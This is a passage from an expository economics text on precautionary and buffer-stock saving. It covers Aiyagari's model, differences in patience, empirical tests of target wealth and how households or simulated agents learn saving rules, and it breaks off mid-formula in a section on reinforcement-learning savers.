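Aiyagari set β at 0.96 (a time preference rate of about 4.2 percent) and α at 0.36, and ruled out borrowing. He varied γ (1, 3 or 5), the standard deviation of log earnings (0.2 or 0.4) and the persistence of earnings (0 to 0.9).

In a steady state, people save just enough to replace worn-out capital, so the saving rate is dK/Y, or αd/(r + d). With full insurance, they save 23.7 percent of output. All three risky economies in the table have a persistence of 0.9.

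| Economy | Return on capital | Capital, in years' output | Saving rate | βR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance | 4.2% | 2.96 | 23.7% | 1.000 |
| Standard deviation 0.2, γ = 1 | 3.9% | 3.02 | 24.1% | 0.998 |
| Standard deviation 0.4, γ = 3 | 1.3% | 3.88 | 31.0% | 0.972 |
| Standard deviation 0.4, γ = 5 | −0.3% | 4.70 | 37.6% | 0.957 |

In the second economy, precaution adds only about half a percentage point to the saving rate. Aiyagari concluded that it adds less than 3 points at moderate and realistic parameter values. In the journal version, *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (1994), he added that the increase could reach 7 to 14 points if earnings were variable and persistent enough. In the last economy, savers hold about twice as much capital as they would with full insurance, although they lose a little on it every year.

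The effect is small under mild risk because desired wealth is very sensitive to the return when βR is close to 1. Savers facing a fixed return of 4.2 percent would want to accumulate forever, but at 3.9 percent they would want only about 3 percent more capital than fully insured savers would hold.

The estimates for severe risk are less reliable. Kirkby (2022), in *Quantitative Macroeconomics*, re-solved the models from fourteen papers with new code and finer grids. Aiyagari's main conclusions held up, and his results for low risk and low risk aversion were accurate, but those for high risk and high risk aversion contained substantial numerical errors. Aiyagari's code is not available.

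Even the mild case is sensitive to how the computer represents income. Huang and Sun (2019) solved the model in a notebook using three possible levels of earnings, where Aiyagari had used seven, and got a saving rate of 24.38 percent instead of 24.14. This difference raises the contribution of precaution from about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

Cozzi (2011), in *Precautionary Savings and Wealth Inequality*, tested a much wider range of assumptions. He drew the parameters at random in eleven ways and solved 2,500 economies for each. Precaution raised the saving rate by at most 11 percent, which would take it from 24 to about 26.6 percent of output. In eight of the eleven sets, the median increase was below 1 percent. Risk aversion and the size of income shocks mattered most, while letting people borrow made little difference. Cozzi centred his draws on values that economists commonly use,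 so the results are strong evidence that the effect is modest in ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence about severe risk.

These models also hold hours of work fixed. If savers who have built up wealth choose to work less, there is less labor to run the machines, so the return on capital falls. Total capital can then end up lower than with full insurance, even though everyone is saving against risk.

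### Savers who differ in patience

The market interest rate can make all savers impatient in this sense because they share the same discount factor, β. If their discount factors differ, no single rate can suit everyone.

In 1928, Frank Ramsey conjectured that such a society would split into two groups, with the patient owning all the capital and the impatient owning none. Robert Becker proved in 1980 that this split holds in the steady state if households cannot borrow and face no risk.

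Without risk, a household with wealth keeps it constant only if βR = 1. Suppose some households have β = 0.96 and others have β = 0.95. At an interest rate of 5.3 percent, the second group would keep its wealth constant, but the first would keep saving and push the return down. The return stops falling at 4.2 percent, where the first group has βR = 1. The second group then has βR = 0.99, so it gradually spends its wealth and ends up living on wages.

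The most patient households' wealth stays finite because the return falls as capital accumulates. In Aiyagari's economy without risk, total capital would be 2.96 times yearly output whether patient households made up half the population or 1 percent of it. At 1 percent, each would own about 296 times the average household's yearly output. After paying to replace worn-out capital, they would together receive about 12 percent of total output on top of their wages.

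Becker described the steady state but left open whether an economy would reach it. Mitra and Sorger proved in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that a model economy with finitely many households does reach it, and that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time.

This outcome depends on a fixed population. In Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, new households keep arriving with no wealth. The patient households must keep adding capital to equip them, which they do only if their βR is above 1. A return that high may lead somewhat less patient households to save too, so several groups can own capital.

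Income risk also prevents patient savers from owning everything. Impatient savers want a reserve against the risk, and patient savers want more wealth than they would hold without it, so the return falls below even the most patient group's rate of time preference. Every group then wants a finite amount of wealth, but the amounts differ enormously. The table uses Carroll and Toche's formula with γ = 2, a return of 3 percent, no income growth and a 0.5 percent yearly chance of permanently losing all labour income.

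| β | βR | Target assets, in years' income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.958 | 7.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.979 | 15 |
| 0.96 | 0.989 | 29 |
| 0.97 | 0.999 | 325 |

Raising β from 0.95 to 0.96 roughly doubles the target, and raising it from 0.96 to 0.97 multiplies the target by eleven. At β = 0.98 there is no target at this return.

Per Krusell and Anthony Smith used this sensitivity to explain why wealth is so unequal, in *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (1998). When all the savers in their model were equally patient, with the same discount factor, the richest 1 percent owned only 3 percent of all wealth, compared with about 30 percent in the United States. They then let the discount factor take three values, equivalent to 0.944, 0.958 and 0.972 a year, with most savers in the middle group. Patience could change about once a generation, so a thrifty parent could have a less thrifty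 child. The share of the richest 1 percent rose to 24 percent.

Krusell and Smith chose the discount factors with the American wealth distribution in mind, so the match is not strong evidence that differences in patience cause inequality. Random returns can also make some savers very rich. But the exercise shows that small differences in patience are enough to produce the match.

### Which traders survive

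Who ends up with the wealth depends on judgement as well as patience, because traders bet on the future and those with poor judgement lose money to others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied which traders keep a share of consumption in the long run and which vanish.

They first assumed complete markets, where traders can buy a claim that pays out in any possible circumstance. Survival then depends entirely on discount factors and beliefs. If events are independent draws and total income stays within fixed bounds, each trader has a score of

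ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the true probability of each event and q is the probability that the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. Traders with less than the highest score eventually lose everything.

Suppose the events are tosses of a fair coin. A trader with β = 0.96 who knows that the coin is fair scores −0.041. A trader with β = 0.97 who thinks heads comes up 60 percent of the time scores −0.051, and so vanishes despite being more patient. If the second trader's estimate were 55 percent, the score would be −0.035 and the first trader would vanish instead. A more cautious trader makes smaller bets, but this does not affect who survives because risk aversion is not in the formula.

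Savers in the Huggett and Aiyagari economies cannot insure their incomes, so their markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley showed that in incomplete markets, survival can also depend on the utility function, and the market may no longer select for accurate beliefs. Coury found that, whatever the traders' discount factors, incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never converge to the truth. One reason is that a trader who overestimates the risk of bad years saves more, as a more patient trader would, and can therefore accumulate wealth at the expense of traders who judge the risk correctly.

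### When the return does not fall

If returns don't fall as wealth grows, patient savers accumulate wealth without limit. Hayashi points out that at a constant interest rate, households generally divide into those whose wealth shrinks to zero or a subsistence level and those whose wealth goes to infinity.

One case is a technology in which the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. This is impossible in Aiyagari's model, because the number of workers is fixed and each has more and more machines to operate. But if machines can replace workers easily enough, as in an example Robert Solow gave in 1956, the return falls at first and then levels off. The table compares the net return on capital under three technologies, with 8 percent of capital wearing out each year. The middle one is Y = (0.36√K + 0.64√L)².

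| Capital per worker | Aiyagari's technology | Machines replace workers easily | Constant returns to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 12.2% | 28% |
| 100 | −6.1% | 7.3% | 28% |
| 1,000 | −7.6% | 5.7% | 28% |
| No limit | −8% | 5.0% | 28% |

In the middle column, the return falls steeply for a long time but never below 5 percent. Savers with a time preference of 4.2 percent would therefore never stop accumulating, even without any risk. A falling return does not guarantee a limit, because the level at which it settles also matters. If their time preference were 6 percent, the return would eventually fall low enough to stop them.

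Aiyagari thought a constant return was a reasonable assumption for a single person in a large market but implausible for a whole economy. In an article reprinted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* (1997), he objected to tests of Friedman's theory that applied a constant interest rate to national consumption, because that would require a way of storing goods at a constant return.

The other case is a saver who is small relative to the market. When a household or a small country can invest abroad, its own saving does not lower the world interest rate. It therefore behaves like the single savers in the earlier models, and if it is patient enough, it accumulates wealth without limit as long as it stays small.

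One saver's effect on the return can stay small for a long time. A saver who owns one millionth of the world's capital, and whose wealth grows 3 percent a year faster than the total, would need about 470 years to own all of it. At 10 percent a year, it would take about 145. The return would start to fall before then, but for most of that time the saver would have no reason to slow down.

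## Tests of target wealth in surveys, bank records and experiments, from 1997

The models make definite predictions, but economists can still choose how patient and cautious the savers in them are. The predictions are hard to test on real households, mainly because a survey can record how much a family owns but not what the money is for. The same savings account could pay for a spell of unemployment, a house or retirement.

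### Wealth and income risk

If people save as a precaution, those with riskier incomes should hold more wealth. In *The Nature of Precautionary Wealth* (1997), Carroll and Andrew Samwick found that they do, using an American survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. But wealth rose less with uncertainty about permanent income than it would if people were patient enough to start saving for retirement when young. They concluded that people behave like buffer-stock savers for most of their working lives.

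Carroll and Samwick then estimated how much of this wealth was due to risk in *How Important Is Precautionary Saving?* (1998). They calculated what each household would have held if its income had been as safe as that of the safest group, and found that wealth in their sample would have been 32 to 50 percent lower.

Erik Hurst, Annamaria Lusardi, Arthur Kennickell and Francisco Torralba objected that business owners were responsible for most of this result. Business owners have riskier incomes, and they are also richer, possibly for reasons unrelated to caution. If every employee held two years' income and every business owner held six, however risky their own income was, nobody would be responding to risk, but a regression that pooled both groups would still show wealth rising with risk. In the data, the relationship was strong in the full sample and almost vanished without the business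 owners, as Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri recount in *A Direct Test of the Buffer-Stock Model of Saving* (2008). Within either group, precaution explained at most about a tenth of wealth.

Comparing saving across jobs can also create a bias in the other direction, understating how much a given person saves because of risk. Jappelli and Pistaferri (2020), in *Permanent Income Shocks, Target Wealth, and the Wealth Gap*, point out that people who don't mind risk may choose risky jobs and then save no more than anyone else. They cite a study that used German reunification as a natural experiment to get around this problem. It found evidence of precautionary saving and found that the bias was important.

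Age also complicates these comparisons. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Jonathan Parker (2002) simulated lifetimes of earning and spending to find the preferences that best matched American households. They concluded that people save mainly as a precaution when young, and mainly for retirement and bequests after about 40. Carroll's simulations put the change at 45 or 50. A 55-year-old with ten years' income in the bank is therefore not evidence against a precautionary target, and the fairest tests use younger households.

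### Asking people what they need

A more direct approach is to ask people how large a reserve they want, as the American Survey of Consumer Finances did in 1995 and 1998. Most answers were between $5,000 and $10,000, or one to two months' income. Kennickell and Lusardi (2005), in *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Motive*, found that nearly every type of household wanted some reserve, but the desired reserves came to only 8 percent of total wealth.

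This is far below Carroll and Samwick's 32 to 50 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Someone with a large retirement account can draw on it in an emergency and has little need for a separate reserve. Because the same dollar can serve both purposes, there is no single correct way to divide wealth between retirement and emergencies.

Scott Fulford found in 2015 that the reserves Americans said they wanted were much smaller than standard models predict, and that people who thought their income was uncertain did not want larger ones. He thought households were saving for unexpected expenses rather than for drops in income. A saver who fears a broken boiler or a hospital bill could still have a target, but economists who measure only income risk would get its size wrong.

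### The Italian test that rejected the model

The Bank of Italy asked a similar question in its household survey in 2002 and 2004. Jappelli and colleagues treated the answers as targets, using 5,911 households with heads aged 20 to 50, the group most likely to behave as the model predicts. The median answer was 25,000 euros, slightly more than a year's income. Three-quarters of households had less than their target in financial assets, but only 28 percent fell short when houses and other property were included.

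If these households were buffer-stock savers, those above their target should have been spending more. Let m be a household's cash on hand, m* its target and c its spending, all divided by permanent income. The test uses the ratio

θ = Cov(m − m*, c) / Cov(m − m*, m)

θ is roughly the share of each extra euro that households spend when they have more than they want. If households further above their targets have 1,000 euros more on average and spend 300 euros more a year, θ is 0.3.

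Jappelli and colleagues simulated 1,000 savers in Carroll's model, with discount factors between 0.86 and 0.96, to find out what θ should be. They got a θ of 0.62, and every other set of assumptions they tried gave a value between 0.45 and 0.76. The table compares this result with the survey, counting all property as cash on hand.

| Households | Extra spending per extra euro, in cents |
|---|---|
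| Simulated buffer-stock savers | 62 |
| All Italian households in the sample | 1.2 |
| Aged 20 to 30 | 2.0 |
| Employees | 1.7 |
| Self-employed | 0.8 |
| More impatient | 1.1 |
| Less impatient | 1.2 |
| Same households in 2002 and 2004 | 0.7 |

(An earlier survey had asked some of these households how much they would pay to receive a prize of 5,000 euros immediately instead of in a year. The average was 150 euros, and Jappelli and colleagues classed those who would pay more as impatient.)

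Survey errors could lower the estimate, but to explain a gap this large they would have to account for more than 95 percent of the variation in measured wealth. The buffer-stock model also implied that households with more than 60,000 euros should have been running their wealth down, but their median saving was about 6,500 euros, more than that of households with under 10,000. The median ratio of wealth to income tripled between the ages of 20 and 50, whereas young buffer-stock savers should keep it roughly constant.

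These results are strong evidence that Italians under 50 were not simply holding a reserve, but weaker evidence that their wealth included no reserve. The estimate of 1.2 cents is too low even for a household that spends only the interest on its savings, which would be about 2.5 cents at the rate Jappelli and colleagues assumed for Italy. Most differences in wealth therefore probably did not come from recent good or bad luck, the source of those differences in the simulation. A family with a paid-off house has far more wealth than it needs for emergencies, but it may not regard any of the house as surplus. Jappelli and colleagues suspected that saving for a home or for retirement explained much of what they found.

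### Do targets move with income?

Two of the three economists, Jappelli and Pistaferri, later found more support for Carroll's model using more data. In the published version of *Permanent Income Shocks, Target Wealth, and the Wealth Gap* (2025), they found that when a household's permanent income changes, its stated wealth target changes by about the same percentage, as the model predicts.

They followed the same households across six waves of the Italian survey between 2002 and 2016. This removes a bias that affects any comparison between different people. For instance, if people who like saving also work hard, they will have both high incomes and high targets, even if nobody adjusts their target when their income changes.

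The survey records income but not which part of it is permanent. To separate the two, Jappelli and Pistaferri relied on the fact that a permanent raise stays, while a bonus raises income one year and makes it fall back the next. If V is the variance of yearly income growth and C is the covariance between growth in one year and growth in the next, then

variance of permanent changes = V + 2C

Temporary changes in income make C negative, so adding 2C to V removes their contribution. They estimated V at about 0.133 and C at −0.056, so V + 2C is about 0.021. This means only about a sixth of the variation in income growth is permanent. In essence, they then divided the covariance between income growth and growth in the stated target by 0.021.

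The estimate was 0.83, so a permanent raise of 10 percent increases target wealth by about 8 percent. The standard error was 0.14, so the estimate is compatible with values from about 0.57 to 1.10. When targets could also respond to temporary income, that response was close to zero, as the model predicts, but the response to permanent income fell to 0.60. It was 0.73 in a version where people's preferences could drift over time. Both figures are below 1 by more than chance would normally explain. Among the self-employed, who are most exposed to a bad year, the estimate was only 0.40 and not clearly different from zero.

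Stated targets probably rise with lasting income, but it is less certain that they rise in exact proportion to it. The finding doesn't show that people calculate a target from their fears and their impatience, since someone who has heard that a sensible family keeps a year's pay in the bank would give the same answers.

### How fast households close the gap

People may also name a target and then ignore it. Two-thirds of the Italian households had less than they said they needed. Median cash on hand, defined here as financial assets plus one month's income, was about 9,000 euros, while the median target was about 20,000.

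Jappelli and Pistaferri therefore checked whether households moved towards their targets between surveys two years apart. They measured both the gap and the change in wealth in logarithms, so that a household with half its target wealth counts as equally far away whether it is rich or poor. They then ran the same regression on simulated buffer-stock savers.

| | All | Below target | Above target |
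|---|---|---|---|
| Italian households | 21% | 29% | 11% |
| Simulated: 1% interest, γ = 2.5, β = 0.92 | 23% | 28% | 19% |
| Simulated: 4% interest, γ = 2, β = 0.92 | 16% | 23% | 11% |

The figures are the share of the gap that closes in two years. Jappelli and Pistaferri describe the first one as closing the gap in about ten years, which would be true if households closed the same amount every year. If they close 21 percent of the remaining gap every two years, as savers in the model roughly do, half the gap remains after six years and almost a third after ten. Six years is within the range from Carroll and Toche's formula, where closing half the gap took between four and eleven years, depending on patience.

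Both real and simulated savers move toward their target wealth faster from below than from above. In the model, this is because having too little wealth hurts a saver more than having too much.

I would not put much weight on the asymmetry, though, because in their 2020 draft Jappelli and Pistaferri found instead that people above their targets adjusted faster. That draft used the same survey waves but a different regression, and it estimated that the gap closed in about three and a half years.

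Errors in the data can also look like a return to the target. If a household overstates its savings in one interview and reports them correctly in the next, it will seem to have been above its target and to have come down. Jappelli and Pistaferri corrected for this by using the gap from an earlier survey, which lowered the two-year figure from 21 to about 14 percent. Their regression also includes a constant, so it can show that households far below their targets catch up with those nearer to them, but not that any household eventually reaches its target.

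### Why the two Italian verdicts differ

Jappelli and Pistaferri call their later test much more powerful than the 2008 test. The later test did not need an estimate of each household's permanent income, used six surveys instead of two, and could allow for lasting differences between households.

The last of these reasons cannot explain much. The 2008 study also followed some households over time, which lowered its estimate from 1.2 cents to 0.7. Given the study's figures for income growth, the interest rate and income risk in Italy, a household's ratio of wealth to income would fall back only if the household spent more than about 3.5 cents of each extra euro.

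The definition of wealth may matter more. The 2008 study counted at least a quarter of the value of houses and other property as cash on hand, while the later study counted only financial assets and a month's income. The two results are compatible if Italians manage their bank balances as a reserve and accumulate property for other reasons. In that case, the model describes their bank balances but gives little guidance about their total wealth.

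### A laboratory test

Experimenters can control conditions that surveys can't measure, including exactly how much a person can borrow. Duffy and Orland (2025), in *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings*, had 150 students at the University of California, Irvine, play through three-period "lives". In each period, they received a random income averaging 70 and chose how much to spend. Spending c earned them 0.77 ln(c) dollars, so the payment itself made them prudent. There was no interest, and students had to repay all loans in the next period.

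In the experiment, income could be anything from 35 to 105 for 100 students and from 60 to 80 for the other 50. Every student played 15 lives in which they could borrow in the second period and 15 in which they could not. Students who know they won't be able to borrow later should save more, or borrow less, in the first period, like the quadratic saver in the earlier three-period example.

The students instead saved slightly less in the first period when they faced the limit, by 1.7 with the wide range of incomes and 2.0 with the narrow one. Most of the other predictions held. Students with the riskier income saved about 7 more in the first period than those with the safer one, although the predicted difference was only about 4. They also generally saved more in the second period than in the first.

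The failure is weaker evidence against the theory than it sounds, because the limit should have raised average first-period saving by only about 1 with the wide range and 0.4 with the narrow one. Duffy and Orland acknowledge that they would have needed far more students to detect such small effects reliably.

Duffy and Orland also found that many students disliked debt, which plausibly explains the missing effect because a limit on borrowing makes little difference to people who hardly borrow anyway. Students borrowed in only 52 to 63 percent of cases when borrowing was the best choice, but saved in 69 to 85 percent when saving was best. For example, a student with the riskier income who draws 50 in the first period would do best to borrow roughly 9 without the later limit and 6 with it. The lines that Duffy and Orland fitted to the students' choices show actual borrowing of about 2 without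 the limit and 3 with it.

Despite these mistakes, the students' first-period choices earned between 95 and 99 percent of the maximum, and they came closer to the predictions with practice.

The experiment had no interest or discounting, so it tested the fear that makes people build up a reserve but not the impatience that is supposed to limit that reserve. It therefore offers no evidence about whether people have a finite target.

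### Spending by the unemployed

Unlike surveys and laboratory experiments, bank records show what people do with their own money from week to week. Ganong and Noel (2017), in *Consumer spending during unemployment*, studied nearly 200,000 accounts of Americans receiving unemployment benefits. Spending on everyday goods and services fell by 6 percent when people lost their jobs, stayed fairly stable while they received benefits, and fell by another 13 percent when the benefits ran out.

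The second drop is surprising because workers can find out in advance when their benefits will end. A prudent saver who still had no job would cut back earlier and keep some money for that month. Ganong and Noel concluded in a 2019 version of their paper that rational savers with limited access to credit would not let their spending drop this way.

A larger test came during the pandemic, when the US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits from April to July 2020 and $300 a week from January 2021. With the $600 supplement, most unemployed people received more than they had earned at work. *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) tracked the spending of JPMorgan Chase customers through these changes.

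Ganong and colleagues' cleanest comparison relies on delays at overwhelmed state offices. Among people who received their last paycheck at the end of March 2020, some got unemployment benefits in April and others waited until June. Those who were paid promptly spent 42 cents of each extra dollar within a month. For later changes in benefits, the researchers compared unemployed people with similar people who had kept their jobs. They also grouped the unemployed by their bank balances in 2018, before the pandemic.

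| Change in benefits | MPC, low savings in 2018 | MPC, high savings in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or delayed first payment, spring 2020 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| $600 supplement ends, July 2020 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| $300 supplement starts, January 2021 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| $300 supplement ends, September 2021 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

In a buffer-stock model where everyone has the same preferences, people spend a large share of an extra dollar because they are short of cash. But the supplements had moved the median household that lost a job from the 35th to the 65th percentile of the pre-pandemic distribution of bank balances. Ganong and colleagues compare this to winning the lottery, after which the winner's earlier wealth should no longer matter.

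The second row is better evidence against the standard model than the most striking figures, 0.53 and 0.29. People still waiting for their first payment had lost their wages, so money unsurprisingly mattered more to those with little saved. By July, both groups had received the supplement for months, and those with low savings in 2018 still had an MPC twice as high.

Ganong and colleagues tried to reproduce this behaviour with a standard model and a discount factor of 0.99 a month, or about 0.89 a year. The simulated households knew when the supplement would end, saved most of it and adjusted their spending smoothly. Real households spent much more and did not cut back until the money stopped. Making the end of the supplement a surprise to the simulated households corrected the timing, but the predicted changes in spending were still only about half as large as the real ones. To match the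 real changes, Ganong and colleagues had to lower the discount factor of the unemployed to 0.98 a month, or about 0.78 a year.

They then simulated two explanations for the difference between the two groups of savers. When the groups differed only in how much money they had at the start of the pandemic, they spent almost identically once the supplements arrived. When the groups differed in patience, the gap in spending resembled the real one. Low savings therefore seem to result partly from a lasting tendency to spend. They estimate that this tendency accounts for about a third of the difference in MPC between unemployed and employed people in normal times, and that current circumstances account for the rest.

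The theory of target wealth can account for differences in patience. A more impatient saver has a lower target in Carroll's model, so someone with little in the bank in 2018 may have been at their target. The theory has more trouble explaining why people seemed surprised when the extra unemployment benefits stopped. In July 2020 they had some reason to expect more, because Congress was still debating an extension. There was no similar debate in September 2021, yet spending still fell sharply. People may not have followed the news, may have known and failed to act on it, or may still have been learning how to manage an unfamiliar income.

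Other studies that Ganong and colleagues cite found high spending among people with plenty of cash. Norwegian lottery winners with large bank balances spent a substantial part of their prizes, and Brazilian workers who received severance pay increased their spending just as they lost their jobs. A prudent saver would cut spending at that point, since reserves are meant for events like losing a job.

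In *Earnings Instability*, Ganong, Noel and colleagues (2025) studied people who were still employed and found that short-term swings in pay make their spending more volatile. Low-income hourly workers face the largest swings, mostly because their employers change their hours. Savings of one or two months' pay would absorb most of these swings, so many of these workers probably hold less than that or are reluctant to use it.

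## Simple saving rules and how slowly they are learned, from 2001

Deaton and Carroll needed computers to find out how much their savers should hold. Some households seem to manage their bank balances in roughly the way that is optimal in the models, though hardly any of them know the mathematics. Friedman's 1953 explanation for this kind of puzzle was that people can come close to the best behaviour by trial and error, much as a pool player sinks balls without knowing any physics.

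Allen and Carroll (2001), in *Individual Learning About Consumption*, tested whether people can learn to save well by trial and error. They first dismissed the idea that people have a good intuition for the problem. They argued that economists would share that intuition, yet no economist had worked out the answer before fast computers were available.

### A rule with two numbers

The saver in their example earns 70, 100 or 130 a year, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent. It cannot borrow and earns no interest, and it has β = 0.95 and γ = 3. Its best spending rule is a curve with no exact formula. Allen and Carroll replaced the curve with a straight line,

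c = 100 + κ(m − m*)

and had the saver spend everything whenever the line gave more than it had. Here m* is the target for cash on hand, at which the saver spends its average income of 100, and κ is the share of any surplus over the target that it spends at once. The best line has m* = 124 and κ = 0.23.

| Cash on hand | Spent | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 100 | 94 | 6 |
| 124 | 100 | 24 |
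| 150 | 106 | 44 |
| 200 | 118 | 82 |

At the target, the saver keeps a reserve of 24, or about three months' income. (Deaton's rule of thumb is a line of this kind with m* = 100 and κ = 0.3.)

The paper measures how good a rule is by the largest single payment a saver using the exact curve would make to avoid having to use that rule forever. The payment is 0.3, or about one day's income, for the best line, and about 57 for spending all income as it arrives. The line does so well because the exact curve is almost straight over the range where the saver's cash usually lies, and because small departures from the best choice reduce the saver's welfare very little.

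### A million years of practice

A saver who could find these two numbers would therefore not need the full mathematics. Allen and Carroll gave 1,000 simulated savers a list of 400 combinations of m* and κ to try. The only way a saver could judge a rule was to use it for a fixed number of years, add up the discounted utility, return to its original wealth, repeat the trial, and average the results. After testing all 400 rules, it chose the one with the highest average. Allen and Carroll counted a rule as good if its loss was less than 5 by the measure above, and 20 of the 400 were good.

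| Years per trial | Trials per rule | Total years of experience | Savers who chose a good rule | Average cost of the chosen rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4,000 | 7% | 29 |
| 10 | 200 | 800,000 | 13% | 14 |
| 20 | 10 | 80,000 | 34% | 11 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 68% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 200 | 4,000,000 | 86% | 2.8 |

(These savers started without savings. Starting with one or two years' income made little difference to the overall picture.)

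Luck is the main reason the search takes so long. In this example, a year's income has a standard deviation of 19. Over a long life, with each year discounted at 0.95, the total effect of luck in a single trial has a standard deviation of about 61, while the difference between a good rule and the best one is less than 5. A saver would therefore need roughly 150 trials of one rule to bring the standard deviation of the average result down to 5. Making each trial longer doesn't help, because discounting gives the first few years most of the weight, and a saver who has bad luck in those years will think badly of the rule however long the trial lasts.

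Trials can also be too short. With β = 0.95, about 60 percent of the total weight falls on years after the tenth. A ten-year trial leaves out those years and the wealth the saver still has at the end, so rules with a small reserve look better than they are. Repeating the trial 200 times averages out the luck but doesn't remove this bias, which is why so few savers in the second row found a good rule.

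A cleverer search would help, but not enough. Even if the saver had to compare only four rules, it would need about 10,000 years.

Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig had reached a similarly negative result in 1999 with a different method. Their learner gave each rule a score that rose when good results followed its use. Rules that applied in good times earned high scores just because times were good, and the learner kept a habit of spending everything even when it had the best rule available.

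### Feedback every year

Howitt and Özak (2009), in *Adaptive Consumption Behavior*, kept the linear rule but let the saver correct it every year. The saver checks last year's decision against the Euler equation instead of waiting to see how a whole life turns out.

A saver that follows the best line from the example above spends 101 when it has 130. Its marginal utility is then 0.96, on a scale where spending 100 gives 1. If its next income is only 70, it spends 94, and a unit saved the year before is worth 1.14 after discounting. That is more than 0.96, so in hindsight it saved too little. If its next income is 130, it spends 108 and a saved unit is worth only 0.75, so it saved too much. The saver adjusts its two numbers a little after each error. When the line is about right, the errors nearly cancel out over time.

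Each year's error is still mostly luck, but the saver can use every year's error to improve the same two numbers. Howitt and Özak started their savers with random linear rules and measured the loss as a percentage of consumption. With the same income, β and γ as before, the average loss fell from 2.9 percent initially to 1.7 percent after 10 years and 0.95 percent after 25. Getting very close to the optimum took much longer, with 55 percent of savers within half a percent of it after 100 years and 89 percent after 500.

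This saver starts out knowing much more than the one in the earlier search. It knows its own utility function well enough to calculate marginal utility, and it knows the interest rate and its highest and lowest possible incomes. It also knows that it should compare marginal utilities, which economists needed the theory to work out. With this knowledge, it has to remember only ten numbers from one year to the next.

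A rare disaster is much harder to learn about. Howitt and Özak varied the income risk while keeping average income at 100, and counted the savers whose loss was below 3 percent. They then repeated this with savers who knew the probability of every income and so could calculate the average error over all possible outcomes.

| Lowest income and its yearly chance | Learns from own income: after 50 years | After 500 years | Knows all probabilities: after 50 years | After 500 years |
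|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (20%) | 90% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| 30 (5%) | 35% | 70% | 67% | 86% |
| 10 (5%) | 5% | 21% | 23% | 31% |

(γ is 3.5 here.) Mistakes cause the largest losses in the last row, where a saver who spends everything loses 66 percent, and savers also learn the least from experience there.

Savers who gave more weight to recent errors did worse in a stable world, because their two numbers kept changing. Savers who could borrow a little also learned more slowly, because their mistakes did them less harm.

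### Learning from other people

If a million savers could pool their experience, they would gain a million years of it in a single year. Howitt and Özak arranged 200 savers in a circle, and each one combined its own correction with those of its two neighbours. After 100 years, 95 percent were within half a percent of the optimum, compared with 42 percent of savers with the same preferences who learned alone. Averaging over neighbours cancels much of the luck in any one saver's income.

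Other ways of learning from people work less well. *Learning the Optimal Buffer-Stock Consumption Rule of Carroll* (2013) compared several methods in simulations and found that neither imitation nor purely adaptive learning led to satisfactory saving. Savers did better when they formed expectations from a mental model that they kept revising. Imitation can even reduce saving, because spending is easier to see than saving. In the model in *Visibility Bias in the Transmission of Consumption Beliefs and Undersaving* (Han, Hirshleifer and Walden, 2023), people notice their neighbours' spending, conclude that the future must look good and spend more themselves, which their neighbours notice in turn.

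*Learning and Visceral Temptation in Dynamic Saving Experiments* (Brown, Chua and Camerer, 2009) studied how real people learn to save. Brown's thesis, *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* (2008), describes the design in detail. Seventy-two students in California and Singapore each played seven "lives" of 30 periods, with very uncertain incomes and real money at stake. High spending early in a life also reduced the points that later spending earned, which gave the students a second reason to save at the start, besides their uncertain incomes.

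Half the students learned only from their own results. In their first life, they spent too much until about period 20. By the fourth life, their average score was around 80 percent of the optimum, and their spending no longer differed significantly from the best choice given their earlier decisions. The other half first saw the records of three earlier players: the most successful, the least successful and one chosen at random. They came close to the best choices in their first life.

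The students learned in about a hundred periods what the simulated savers of 2001 needed a million years to learn, but they had a lot of help. The instructions explained how incomes were drawn and gave samples. A spreadsheet showed how many points any amount of spending would earn and how much cash it would leave, so the students never had to discover their own utility function. They were also unusually good at mathematics and, unlike real households, could live through four lifetimes.

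A second experiment separated miscalculation from temptation. Thirsty students earned sips of cola and had the same kind of spreadsheet to help them. Those who could drink at once got 179 ml on average, and those who had to wait ten periods for each sip got 226 ml. The students who could drink at once overspent early, and poor arithmetic doesn't explain why those who had to wait did better.

### Savers with neural networks

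Since 2021, several economists have modelled households with reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions work well. In Shi's *Learning from zero* (2021), the saver knew neither its own utility function nor how the economy worked. One neural network chose how much to spend, another estimated the rewards that would follow, and the saver added some randomness to its choices to find out what else might work. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such a saver eventually reaches the optimal rule. Kuriksha's *An Economy of Neural Networks* (2021) pointed out that such learning can take hundreds of thousands or even millions of periods.

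Kuriksha wanted savers who could learn in a reasonable time, and placed them in a model economy like Aiyagari's. Each saver used a neural network to decide how much to save, and every period checked a limited stock of memories to see whether a different choice would have made it happier. Many learned badly, with some stuck saving nothing and others saving far too much, and the mistakes cost roughly a tenth of consumption. Savers who grew up in poor families knew how to manage small savings but had no experience with wealth when they became rich, and they were more likely than others to end up saving too much. Children of the rich were more likely to end up with nothing.

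The savers in Kaplowitz (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, begin with the optimal solution and can drift away from it. Each household has a neural network that estimates V(y, a), the value of taking savings of a into the next quarter when its current income is y. Every quarter, it chooses the savings that maximise

u(c) + βV(y, a)

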